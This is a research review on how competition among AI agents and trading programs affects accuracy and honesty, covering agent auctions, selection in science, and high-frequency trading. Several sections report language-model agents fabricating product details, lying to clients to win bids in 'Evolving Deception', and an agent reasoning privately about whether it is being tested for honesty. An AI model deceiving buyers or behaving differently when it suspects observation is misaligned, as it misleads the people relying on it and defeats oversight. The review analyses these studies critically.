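Profits fell only slightly, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute this to the card showing the models how good they were in general but not which tasks they would fail. An agent that solves 80% of tasks and states 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it makes the same bid on every task, so the buyer can't tell which tasks to give to another agent. Even with the card, the forecasts were slightly less accurate than stating the average pass rate each time. A second possible reason is that the profit figures undercharge for failures. If so, they understate the benefit of the card moving wins away from Gemini, which then failed less often.

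Fradkin and Krishnan also had the six models bid against one another for 50 of the tasks, with a 90-second bidding window. The operator scored each bid on its price and stated chance of success, and gave a failed task to a different model for a second attempt.

| Method | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Auction, first run | 29 |
| Auction, second run | 23 |
| Auction with history information | 28 |
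| One model assigns every task | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 does every task | 24 |

In the second run, Gemini's aggressive bids won it tasks that other models were better placed to solve. The single-bidder simulation could not show this loss. History information seems to have helped, but the version with it differed from the second run by only five tasks, while two runs of the same auction differed by six, so none of these rankings is reliable.

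Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, tested correction by the buyer more thoroughly. Their system, released in July 2026, splits a question into steps and auctions each step between two models. It asks each model for its confidence, from 0 to 1, and corrects the number using results from public benchmarks where the right answers are known. The correction depends on the type of question, so a model can lose credibility in geometry and keep it in programming. The system then scores each model by

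score = p^γ − β × C,

where p is the corrected confidence, γ is a number up to 1 that makes small differences between high confidences count for less, C combines the model's price and slowness, and β sets how much they matter. A buyer in a hurry can therefore pay for speed at a rate it chooses, without giving the job to whoever replies first. In the main tests β was close to zero, so accuracy decided nearly everything.

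| Test | Better single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (scientific papers with figures) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

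On four of the five tests, the auction with raw confidence did worse than the better model alone, but with corrected confidence it did better on all five. The correction also brought stated confidence much closer to actual accuracy. For one Grok model, the average gap between the two fell from 22 percentage points to 2.

Some of the gain on MMLU-Pro came from splitting questions into steps, which raised accuracy to 70.0% before any auction took place. The final 71.9% also relied on telling the system, as it went along, which answers were correct. Without that feedback it reached 70.7%, and a 0.7-point gain over splitting alone could easily be chance on 2,000 questions. The AIME result is also imprecise because the test has only 30 problems. The ten-point gain from correction on SPIQA is much more convincing.

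SPIQA was also a favourable case, because Zhou and colleagues had fitted the correction partly on other questions from the same benchmark. For SciCode they had records from competitive programming but none from scientific code, and the auction only matched the better single model. Past records seem to help to the extent that they resemble the new task, which is consistent with what happened to GPT-5.2's confidence when its tasks became harder.

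Records of past performance may even make the bids unnecessary. In an additional test on questions that need several facts, the corrected auction scored 54.3 on a measure of overlap with the right answer. A simple router scored 54.1 without asking the models anything, by choosing the one that had done best on the most similar past question. Bids are worth collecting when they add information missing from the buyer's records, such as which tools or documents an agent has.

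Agora's models had nothing to gain from winning, so the test covers only honest mistakes. An agent with money at stake could adapt to the correction. If a buyer treats a claim of 95% as 60%, it might start claiming 99%, or return under a new name with no record. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that deceptive bidding emerges when agents revise their strategies over repeated contests.

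## What repeated competition selects for

An owner may tell an agent to hurry because hurrying is rewarded, and an agent may overstate its ability in order to win work. Both habits can also spread unintentionally, because owners and developers who copy a winning agent copy its habits too.

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) makes this argument about research methods. Selection requires that methods vary, that the variation affects success, and that newcomers inherit the methods of the successful. Labs that publish more get more of their students into research jobs, and the students take the lab's habits with them. The methods used across a field can therefore change even if no individual lab changes its own. In the paper's model, every scientist has complete integrity, but selecting labs for output still produces worse methods and more false discoveries.

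Their evidence concerns statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real effect. Across 44 reviews of published social and behavioural research from 1960 to 2011, the average power to detect a small effect was 24%. Power showed no upward trend, although methodologists had been calling for larger samples since 1962. Selection would explain this, but so would scientists knowingly running small studies to publish more. Hill and Stein's finding that protein structures are worse where labs depend on publishing also fits either explanation.

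The earlier example of a race with five rivals suggests how fast selection could work among AI agents. In that race, a hasty agent that answers after 4 seconds earns its payment 54% of the time, and a careful, more accurate one that works for 17 seconds earns it 39% of the time. Suppose owners copy strategies in proportion to what they earn, and λ stays at 0.5 per ten seconds. Each round of copying then multiplies the ratio of hasty agents to careful ones by about 1.4. If hasty agents start as 1% of the market, they become the majority after about 14 rounds, or a little over three months if owners copy once a week. Refunds for wrong answers could keep careful agents ahead, but only if the refunds arrive before owners decide which strategies to copy.

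Selection favours whatever earns most, so it leads to the same deliberation time as the stopping rule. But the two causes call for different remedies. An owner who overestimates the risk of being beaten will slow down after seeing the true figures. Persuading owners to care more about accuracy does less good under selection, because those who listen are outcompeted by those who don't. Selection can also spread honest mistakes, since an overconfident agent wins more auctions and others may then copy its settings.

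### How rewarding priority shrinks samples

Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) applied this reasoning to races in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*. They simulated a population of scientists who compete to be first with a statistically significant result on each question. A larger sample raises a study's power but takes longer to collect, so a rival may publish first. Sample size evolves because each new generation of scientists copies the sample sizes of earlier ones, and more successful choices are copied more often.

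In *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2019), sample sizes shrank over the generations when the first to publish received more than those who came later, and more intense competition shrank them further. The paper gives two measures of the harm: the share of positive findings that are true, and how far an average study should shift a reader's beliefs.

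An illustrative calculation shows why small samples hurt both. Suppose one hypothesis in five is true, and 5% of false ones pass the test by chance. At 80% power, 80% of positive findings are true. At 24% power, the average that Smaldino and McElreath found, only 55% are. A positive finding multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 16 at 80% power and by 4.8 at 24% power.

Larger payoffs for scientists who came second weakened the effect of competition, as the stopping rule would predict. So did start-up costs, the time a scientist must spend on each study before collecting any data. The worked example can show how start-up costs do this. Suppose an agent takes one job after another, each job needs a set-up time k, and the agent learns that a rival has beaten it only when it submits. Its earnings per unit of time are proportional to

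e^(−λt) q(t) / (k + t),

and it should stop when

q′(t)/q(t) = λ + 1/(k + t).

The second term on the right is the pressure to get on to the next job. It exists even without rivals, and a longer set-up reduces it. (The agent may also lose the race during set-up, but that lowers the earnings of hasty and careful strategies in the same proportion.)

| Set-up time | Accuracy with no rivals | Accuracy with five rivals |
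|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| 30 seconds | 80% | 55% |
| 100 seconds | 92% | 63% |

With five rivals, accuracy cannot rise above the 67% that λ allows, however long the set-up time. Longer set-up times mainly discourage agents from doing many quick jobs, whereas a second prize reduces the pressure of the race itself.

Set-up time may also encourage deliberation less in AI agents than in scientists. A scientist can run only so many studies at once, but an owner with enough computing power can start a new copy of the agent for every job. Finishing one job sooner then doesn't let the owner start another sooner, so the second term disappears and set-up time has no effect on deliberation. A compulsory set-up step would help only where computing power is scarce, or where the step itself improves the answer, as looking up the dishwasher's error code does.

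Many reformers want journals to reward negative results more. The model's least expected result was that large rewards for negative results made samples smaller. The reward did not depend on a study's power, and small studies produce many negative results, often because they miss a real effect. A marketplace that paid agents a flat fee for reporting "no fault found" could have the same problem, because agents could earn the fee fastest by checking less carefully.

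Tiokhin's account of the work, *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, quotes a reviewer who found the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". This is fair to say of the central finding, because samples will shrink if small samples win races and winners get copied. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but not how much quality a real market would lose.

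An experiment found that people rush when they race, though it didn't involve selection. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), 260 students guessed whether a grid of 25 hidden tiles was mostly yellow or mostly blue. They could uncover tiles one at a time before guessing, and they gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer. Some students played against the recorded performance of an earlier participant, and their guess counted only if it came sooner or the earlier participant had been wrong. These students uncovered about 3.7 fewer tiles than the others, and their accuracy was seven percentage points lower.

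In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem to uncover each tile, so they could save time by working faster. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made them do so. The students changed their behaviour within a single session, without copying anyone. This suggests that incentive and selection would usually act together in a real market.

### Training on the message that won

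The two main experiments on language models test whether competition for approval makes agents less honest. They are not evidence about haste, because neither varies speed. In both, whoever chooses can read the competing messages before deciding, so an early reply gains nothing.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) come closest to selection in the strict sense, because they trained models on the winning outputs. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. For each item, a model wrote competing messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, commented on the messages and each chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred and discarded the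 rest. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to flag misrepresentation and disinformation. These are the results for text feedback, where a 50% win rate would mean that training made no difference.

| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
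|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false claims were often small and specific. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, when the product description named no material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article reported at least 78. Details like these may make a message more persuasive, and the audience had no way to check them.

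The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14% is also a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. When GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama's pitches three times, it flagged between 1.8% and 2.5% of them, so a rise of 0.3 points could easily be noise. The near-tripling of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is far too large to be noise.

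El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, education and income instead of biography. The trained models again won more contests, and misrepresentation in sales rose for both models under both training methods. Disinformation in elections did not change on average. Disinformation on social media rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three cases. El and Zou measured five harms in all, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harm rates rose in 18 of 20 comparisons for the first audience and 13 of 20 for the second.

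El and Zou compare their trained models with untrained ones, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing, regardless of which message won. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show whether it does. The gain in persuasiveness, at least, carries over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

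The experiment shows that training on winners can make a model less truthful even when nobody wants that and the instructions forbid it. The effect was often small, and sometimes the training made the model more truthful.

### One revision after a contest

In *Evolving Deception*, published in March 2026, Zonghao Ying and colleagues let agents rewrite their own instructions after a contest. They tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, in 50 bidding scenarios. In each scenario, a client describes a job and two agents compete for it, each with a private profile of what it can do. In one example, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer would need 21 days, and the other charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet the brief, so a bidder that admits its limits may lose to one that hides them.

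GPT-4o plays the client, which sees only what the bidders write. It also plays an auditor, which compares each statement with the bidder's profile. Even when the instructions did not mention deception, 84% to 94% of single-proposal sessions contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model.

Each agent revises its strategy once. It reads the transcript and the result, reflects on why it won or lost, and writes itself a new strategy. These figures are averages over the six models, still with no mention of deception.

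| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contests won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with a falsehood | 88% | 94% |
| Turns with a falsehood | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Most of the dishonesty was there before any revision. The large change is in the win rate, which rose from 6% to 37%, but that figure is hard to trust. The client's instructions require it to name a winner, yet the two bidders' reported win rates never add up to more than 16% in the single-proposal sessions, while they add up to 100% in the longer debates. Some of the rise may therefore reflect how often the client picked anyone at all. The two measures of falsehood are also inconsistent. If each session has one turn, the share of sessions with a falsehood must equal the share of turns with one, but before revision they are 88% and 48%.

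A smaller test used ten scenarios and three models, all with permission to deceive, and varied the advice agents received before revising. After advice to compete honestly, Gemini won every contest, and about 40% of its turns contained a falsehood, compared with 82% after a revision without advice. But Gemini and Kimi K2 made more false claims after the honest advice, 5.3 to 5.4 per session compared with about 3.7, so the advice seems to have concentrated the falsehoods in fewer turns. After advice to deceive, Kimi K2 won 90% of its contests and made 5.5 false claims per session.

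The evidence that deception has an advantage comes mostly from how well strategies transferred to nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after advice to deceive, while Qwen won 67% after advice to be honest. If each strategy was tried once per scenario, Qwen's two results differ by three contests.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once a population adopts it, no rival strategy can spread. A single agent revising its strategy once cannot show this. In reflections after a neutral revision, Gemini chose to deceive in 80% of turns, and the agents later acknowledged every falsehood the auditor had found, so they probably did not deceive out of ignorance. Because they chose to deceive, the experiment shows agents learning which strategies succeed, rather than dishonesty spreading without a choice.

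Human review mostly supports using GPT-4o as both client and auditor. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with the client's choice of winner 96% of the time. They also largely agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The auditor may be strict in some cases, such as if it treats an offer to work below the private minimum price as a lie when it could be a genuine discount.

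The more serious limitation is how little any client in this position could know about the bidders. It is instructed to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, but it has no references to check, never sees the finished work and has no memory of earlier contests. People who read the same transcripts chose the same winners, so a more capable client would probably not have done much better. The results apply to buyers who choose based on promises and never find out whether the seller kept them. A collection window would not protect such buyers, because these clients already ignored arrival order.

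### When agents remember one another

Agents that meet repeatedly can punish a broken promise. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, October 2026), five coding agents shared one machine for running programs. Each agent had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation, usually within 25 minutes, and could make progress only with time on the machine. Before each allocation, the agents bid credits, argued for a place in the queue, exchanged private messages and voted on the order. Replying quickly did not earn an agent priority.

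When memory lasted across rounds, some agents built reputations and kept their promises. GLM-5.3 agents offered or repaid favours in 18% of rounds and formed coalitions in 27%, but did neither without that memory. Claude Opus 5 showed concern for its reputation in 30% of rounds. But coalitions occasionally shut out an agent with an equally good claim.

The cooperation could also break down into bidding wars late in a run. Kumar and colleagues think this may be partly because each agent wrote a report after every task, which encouraged it to drop any strategy that had not got the task done. This selected against keeping promises when the benefit came later.

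*SCARCE* gives no rate of misreporting. Its judges, three language models, sorted the agents' messages into 21 types of behaviour, two of which resemble misreporting. "Cheap talk", claims that an agent loses nothing by making and that others cannot verify, appeared in up to 15% of rounds, but these claims may be true. "Divide-and-conquer", in which an agent tells two others inconsistent things, sometimes by inventing facts, appeared in under 1% of rounds and for only one model, GLM-5.2.

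GLM-5.3 sometimes declined to ask for machine time when its deadline had already passed, which looks honest. But in several of these cases it considered in its private reasoning whether the situation was a test of honesty, so it might act differently when it did not suspect one. Researchers should be able to calculate a rate of misreporting from the same runs, because agents often claim urgency when they ask to go first, and the system tracks how much time and credit each agent really has left.

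## Fast trading and the accuracy of prices

Trading programs have raced one another on stock exchanges for about two decades, so researchers have far more data on them than on any agent marketplace. Here, answer quality means the accuracy of the share price, which is in effect the market's estimate of what the share is worth given all the company's future earnings.

Nobody can look up the correct price of a share, but we can use later prices to check an earlier one in two ways. The first is to see whether a price change reverses. If a share falls from $50.00 to $49.80 and is back at $50.00 a minute later, with no news in between, the fall was probably an error. The second is to look at price changes around scheduled news. If traders have worked out a company's quarterly results in advance, most of the price change will happen before the company announces them.

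Prices rarely pass the second check completely. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) shows that earnings announcements almost always make the announcing company's share price jump. Some surprise is probably unavoidable because of a paradox that the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1980. *High frequency trading and price efficiency* explains that research costs money, and nobody would pay for it if prices already contained everything it could reveal. An accurate price therefore depends both on finding out something new about a company and on getting what somebody already knows into the price. Fast trading could help with the second while discouraging the first.

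### Trading in the right direction

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very often and hold shares only briefly. Nasdaq gave academics records that show which trades involved these firms. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan used the records in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014) and found that high-frequency traders on the whole make prices more accurate.

The working-paper version, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), covers 26 firms trading 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009. It splits each price into two parts,

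p = m + s,

where m is an estimate of the share's value, whose changes last, and s is a temporary error that fades. Suppose a pension fund sells a large holding and pushes a share from $50.00 down to $49.90, although nothing about the company has changed. Then m is still $50.00 and s is −$0.10. A trader who buys at $49.90 helps to remove the error, and one who sells makes it worse. High-frequency traders mostly helped to remove such errors. They also tended to buy when the lasting part of the price was rising and sell when it was falling, even on the most volatile days.

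These results come from orders that accepted another trader's standing offer. The firms' own standing offers did worse, because better-informed traders tended to accept them just before the price moved.

The fast firms' trades only predicted price changes less than three or four seconds ahead, and they followed information that was already partly public, such as economic announcements and the balance of waiting buy and sell orders. Somebody saving for retirement gains almost nothing from a price that is right three seconds sooner. Removing temporary errors is probably worth more, since anyone who trades while the price is wrong may lose money. But the fast firms also impose costs on the traders whose offers they accept, including through latency arbitrage.

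The data also cannot show what prices would have been without these firms. Every purchase is also a sale, so if high-frequency traders as a group trade in the right direction, everyone else as a group must trade in the wrong one. Without high-frequency traders, some of the others might have corrected the same errors a little later. Brogaard and colleagues discuss two studies that come closer to a comparison. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2012) found that trading became more expensive for retail investors and others after a change in an exchange's message fees led high-frequency traders to cut back. Hagströmer and Norden (2012) concluded from changes in the minimum price step that these traders reduce price swings within the day. Both results favour fast trading, but they concern costs and volatility more than accuracy.

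### When machines misread the news

Programs can also race to trade on news before people have read it. RavenPack, a data company, sells software that reads each article on the Dow Jones newswire. About 0.3 seconds after an article appears, customers receive a rating of whether the news is good or bad and a score from 0 to 100 for the article's relevance to each company mentioned. Prices respond to articles that score above 90 for relevance and hardly at all to the rest.

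Researchers cannot easily tell whether a price moved because of the label or because of the news itself. In *First to “Read” the News*, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015) separated the two effects by using the software's mistakes. RavenPack launched the service in April 2009, released a more accurate version in September 2012, and ran each version over old articles going back to 2004. Where the versions disagreed, von Beschwitz and colleagues treated the newer one as correct, which let them find relevant articles that the old version had marked irrelevant and irrelevant ones it had marked relevant.

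The main comparison covers about 322,000 pairs of a company and an article relevant to it. When the label was correct, the share of the two-minute price response that came in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points higher, a tenth above the average. Trading volume also shifted towards the first five seconds. Neither difference existed before April 2009, when nobody could yet trade on the labels, which is good evidence that the labels caused them. The faster trading also raised costs for other traders, because the gap between buying and selling prices widened more in those five seconds.

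When an irrelevant article was labeled "relevant", the fast answer was wrong, but prices at first moved about as much as they did for articles that were relevant. After about 30 seconds, roughly the time a quick human reader needs, prices began to move back, and most of the movement had disappeared within two minutes. The initial overreaction is statistically significant, but the reversal, estimated at about the same size, is not, probably because there were few such articles.

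These effects are tiny in dollar terms. The average relevant article moved a price by about 0.02% in two minutes, or one cent on a $50 share, and a correct label added less than a quarter of a cent in the first five seconds. In the later, published version, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020) describe the distortions from wrong labels as small and quickly corrected. But RavenPack is only one supplier, so the total effect of machine-read news is probably larger.

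Traders also seem to have noticed how accurate the labels were. In industries where the ratings had predicted prices better over the previous six months, the labels had a larger effect on the first five seconds of trading. Von Beschwitz and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in past accuracy made the effect 57% to 100% larger. A buyer who discounts an agent's claims based on its past record does much the same thing, but a trader gets the feedback free and within two minutes.

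### Less research before the news

Harm to research would not show up in two minutes of prices. To look for it, Brian Weller developed a measure called the price jump ratio. It takes the return from one day before an earnings announcement to two days after, and divides it by the return over the whole month up to that point. If a share rises 10% over the month and four of those points come around the announcement, the ratio is 0.4. A higher ratio means that less of the news was in the price beforehand. (The ratio is not informative when the monthly return is close to zero.)

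In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, Weller (2018) studied 54,879 stock-quarters (each is one company in one quarter). Prices before an announcement contained 9% to 13% less information for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading. The effect appeared up to a month before the announcement.

A plausible reason is that algorithms take part of the profit from research. An investor who has studied a company for weeks usually buys in many small orders to avoid pushing the price up. If algorithms detect the pattern after the first few orders, they can raise their prices or buy ahead, and the investor pays more for the rest. Research that would otherwise have been barely profitable is then not worth doing.

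Algorithmic traders may also choose stocks for reasons related to how much research there is to do. To address this, Weller used share price as an indirect source of variation in algorithmic trading. Prices move in steps of at least one cent, which is a larger fraction of the price for a $5 share than for a $100 share, and algorithms trade more where that fraction is small. This method helps only if share price is otherwise unrelated to how much people research the company, which is open to doubt.

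A government experiment avoids that problem. From October 2016 to October 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission raised the minimum price step from one cent to five for about 1,200 randomly chosen smaller companies and left it at one cent for about 1,400 others. A larger step makes speed less valuable, because jumping ahead of another trader's offer costs more and quotes need updating less often. Lee and Watts (2018), in *Tick Size Tolls*, found that algorithmic trading fell by about 11% in the companies with the five-cent step.

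Prices in that group then reflected more of the earnings news in advance. Returns before the announcement predicted the earnings surprise better, and the jump ratio fell. More people also looked up the companies' filings on the regulator's website in the days before an announcement, which is the most direct sign that research increased. Lee and Watts found no slowdown afterwards in how prices absorbed the announcement, which was another possible explanation for the lower jump ratio.

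The larger step widened the gap between buying and selling prices by about 0.24 percentage points and reduced trading volume by 18%. Slower algorithms may not have caused the extra research, because a larger step changes the rewards for everyone who trades. Other studies of the experiment differ on whether prices became more accurate, depending on how they measured accuracy. Still, randomisation makes this study better evidence than Weller's, and the two studies' results are in the same direction.

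### How a cheap quick signal can displace a better one

In the races between scientists and between repair agents, quality fell because each competitor hurried. Dugast and Foucault (2018), in *Data abundance and asset price informativeness*, describe how quality can also fall when careful traders take as long as before, because fewer of them find the work worth doing.

In the model, a share will turn out to be worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its price starts at ½. Traders can buy a raw signal, which arrives early and is the true value with probability θ and a coin toss otherwise. They can also buy a processed signal, which arrives one period later and reveals whether the raw signal was real or noise. A dealer sees the total of all orders, but not who sent them, and sets the price at the share's expected value.

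Suppose the raw signal is 1. If enough traders act on it, the dealer can infer the signal from their orders and raises the price to (1 + θ)/2. If few do, the price may stay at ½. The working-paper version, Dugast and Foucault (2017), derives what this does to the value of the processed signal. For the first trader to buy it, the expected profit is

- θ/2 if the price has not moved,
- θ(1 − θ) if it has.

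In the first case, the signal is real with probability θ, and the trader then buys something worth 1 for ½. In the second case, the trader earns only (1 − θ)/2 from a real signal, because the price has already risen. But if the signal was noise, the trader can sell something worth ½ on average for (1 + θ)/2, gaining θ/2. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an expected profit of θ(1 − θ).

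With θ = 0.75, the early price movement halves the careful trader's profit, from 0.375 to 0.1875. With θ = 0.25, it raises the profit from 0.125 to 0.1875. Quick signals therefore damage research when they are usually right, because they reduce the reward for careful work. When they are usually noise, they create errors that careful traders make money by correcting.

Dugast and Foucault then let the price of each signal adjust until its buyers and sellers just break even. If θ is above about 0.29, a fall in the cost of the raw signal always reduces demand for the processed one. If θ is below that, a fall in cost can increase demand for the processed signal, but only if the raw signal is cheap enough and the processed one expensive enough.

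Their example uses θ = 0.75 and a cost of 0.06 for producing the processed signal. The model's formulas give the following results, where accuracy is the share of the initial squared error that trading removes from the price.

| Cost of producing the raw signal | Accuracy in the short run | Accuracy in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Too high for anyone to sell it | 0% | 67% |
| 0.08 | 39% | 62% |
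| 0.05 | 47% | 47% |
| 0 | 56% | 56% |

As the raw signal gets cheaper, the price becomes more accurate early on. Long-run accuracy falls slightly at first, then drops sharply when the raw signal costs a little under 0.06, because the total profit from trading on the processed signal no longer covers the cost of producing it and so nobody produces it. Long-run accuracy improves again as the raw signal gets cheaper still, but it reaches only 56% even when the raw signal is free, below the 67% that careful traders achieved alone.

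The loss does not occur if the processed signal would be too expensive to produce anyway, since a cheaper raw signal can then only help. In the model, making the processed signal cheaper never reduces accuracy and usually raises it. Applying the model to a real market requires a value for θ, which is hard to estimate because it depends on what researchers would have found later.

### Seconds and weeks

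Most of these findings are compatible because they cover different lengths of time. Brogaard and colleagues studied periods of seconds and found that fast traders move prices towards their lasting level. Von Beschwitz and colleagues studied periods of up to two minutes and found a faster response to news, with errors that traders soon corrected. Weller studied the month before an announcement and found less information in the price. Fast trading can get existing news into prices sooner while reducing how much new information people look for.

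A rough calculation suggests that the longer period matters more. Suppose a share ought to rise by $10, and research normally moves it $5 before the announcement. If fast trading reduces that $5 by a tenth, the price might be 50 cents further from its proper level for ten trading days, or 3,900 minutes. If fast trading also makes the price complete its rise one minute sooner after the announcement, it removes an error of about $5 for that minute. Multiplying each error by its duration gives a loss of 1,950 dollar-minutes and a gain of about 5. The comparison is crude because trading is much heavier just after an announcement, but no reasonable weighting would make up so large a difference.

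Price errors that persist can also affect decisions outside the market. Managers learn from their company's share price when they decide what to build or buy. Yan (2019), in a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, found that corporate investment responds less to share prices when there is more algorithmic trading, and that companies perform worse after periods with a lot of it. Both results would be expected if prices gave managers less new information, although other explanations are possible.

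Cheaper short-term data may have a similar effect on financial analysts. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard argue in *Does Big Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* that analysts respond by spending their effort differently, which improves their short-term forecasts but may make their long-term ones worse.

Bai, Philippon and Savov (2015), whose work Dugast and Foucault discuss, found that over the long run prices had become less informative across all US stocks but more informative for the large companies in the S&P 500. They attribute the overall decline to changes in the kinds of companies listed. Cheap, quick signals are another possible cause, but the trend alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

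### Where language-model traders fit

Trading systems that run on language models are extremely slow by the standards of these markets. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 published designs. They timed the most widely used one, TradingAgents, in which models acting as analysts, researchers and risk managers debate before each trade. They took their other figures from earlier literature.

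| Type of trading | Typical latency |
|---|---|
| High-frequency | under 0.0001 seconds |
| Other algorithmic | under 0.1 seconds |
| Within the day | about 1 second |
| Daily or longer | about 10 seconds |
| TradingAgents | over 240 seconds |

The time for TradingAgents is the median of five runs with the smallest model it supports and the shortest reasoning, so other settings would be slower. All 15 designs have to wait for a model to generate text, and in ten the agents also wait for one another's messages.

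TradingAgents takes four minutes, so it cannot join a race that lasts three seconds, and the findings of Brogaard and colleagues have little bearing on its effect on prices. It would also be too late for the news races, because by the time it reacted to a mislabelled article, people would have read the article and mostly corrected the price. But its design causes this delay, since the single models in HFTBench took less than a second or slightly more. A language model that only has to rate a headline could do roughly RavenPack's job, and the evidence on mislabelled news would then apply to it.

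It may be impossible to tell from many published results whether slowness matters. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 systems that researchers had tested on real or simulated trading, and only 47 of the studies describe how orders are executed. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a reported profit assumes a price that would no longer have been available four minutes later.

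The findings about research are more likely to carry over, because four minutes is very quick compared with the week an analyst might spend on a company. The effect on prices depends on which of the two signals the agents make cheaper. If an agent skims a filing and is right fairly often, it supplies a raw signal and may drive out the analyst. If it does the analyst's whole job at a fraction of the cost, it supplies a processed signal, and prices should become more accurate. *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2021) finds a similar split in a later model. More computing power leads traders to keep searching until they find better predictors, whereas more abundant data can lead them to settle for worse ones. Language models plausibly bring both more computing power and more abundant data.

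Slow agents can still make prices badly wrong if they all make the same mistake. Wang and Saxena gave three current models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, a single fake headline about a company whose shares they held, and all three sold everything. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. Each simulated agent sold its whole position in one order, which real investors might not allow, so the result is more a warning than a forecast. In the RavenPack case, the people who corrected the price had read the article for themselves. If the slower readers are also language models and believe the same headline, there may be no buyers to correct the price.

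Weller's measure could help show which effect is stronger. Robinhood, a retail broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. If such agents are doing research that used to be too expensive, share prices should jump less when small companies with few analysts announce their earnings. If the agents are mainly displacing analysts, the jumps should get larger.

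## Races over stale prices, and auctions that ignore arrival order

Racing on an exchange costs money even when it leaves prices accurate. Much of the cost comes from latency arbitrage, which means profiting from public news by trading against a quoted price before the trader who posted it can update it. Every firm in the race sees the same news at the same moment, so the profit goes to the firm whose order arrives first under the exchange's first-come rule, and that firm has done no research to earn it.

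### What a stale quote costs

Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for $100.00, its current value, and public news then raises the value to $100.10. Ten equally fast firms react. The firm that made the offer tries to cancel it, and the other nine try to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so each firm has a one-in-ten chance of being first. Nine times out of ten, a buyer's order arrives before the cancellation, and the buyer pays $100.00 for a share worth $100.10. On average, the firm that made the offer therefore loses 9 cents a share, and each of the nine buyers gains 1 cent.

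The quoting firm recovers the loss by widening its spread, the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells. The people who pay are ordinary investors, who trade for their own reasons and take no part in the race. Say the firm sells to ten of them for every piece of news and charges each x cents more than the share is worth. The markup also shrinks the buyers' prize after the news to 10 − x cents, so the firm breaks even when

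10x = 0.9(10 − x),

which gives a markup of 0.83 cents. The firm will want slightly more than that, because it could stop quoting and join the buyers, who each win a tenth of the races. Adding this forgone profit, 0.1(10 − x), to the right-hand side gives 10x = 10 − x and a markup of 0.91 cents. The number of firms has dropped out of the equation, so extra competitors do not make trading cheaper for investors.

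Firms in this position also overspend on speed. If one of the nine buyers gets a faster connection, it wins every race and earns 10 cents per race instead of an average of 1. Its rivals then have to get faster connections too, and each firm is back to winning one race in ten but has a connection to pay for. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges, which gives firms something to race for even when they are equally fast and have the same information.

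### Counting the races in London

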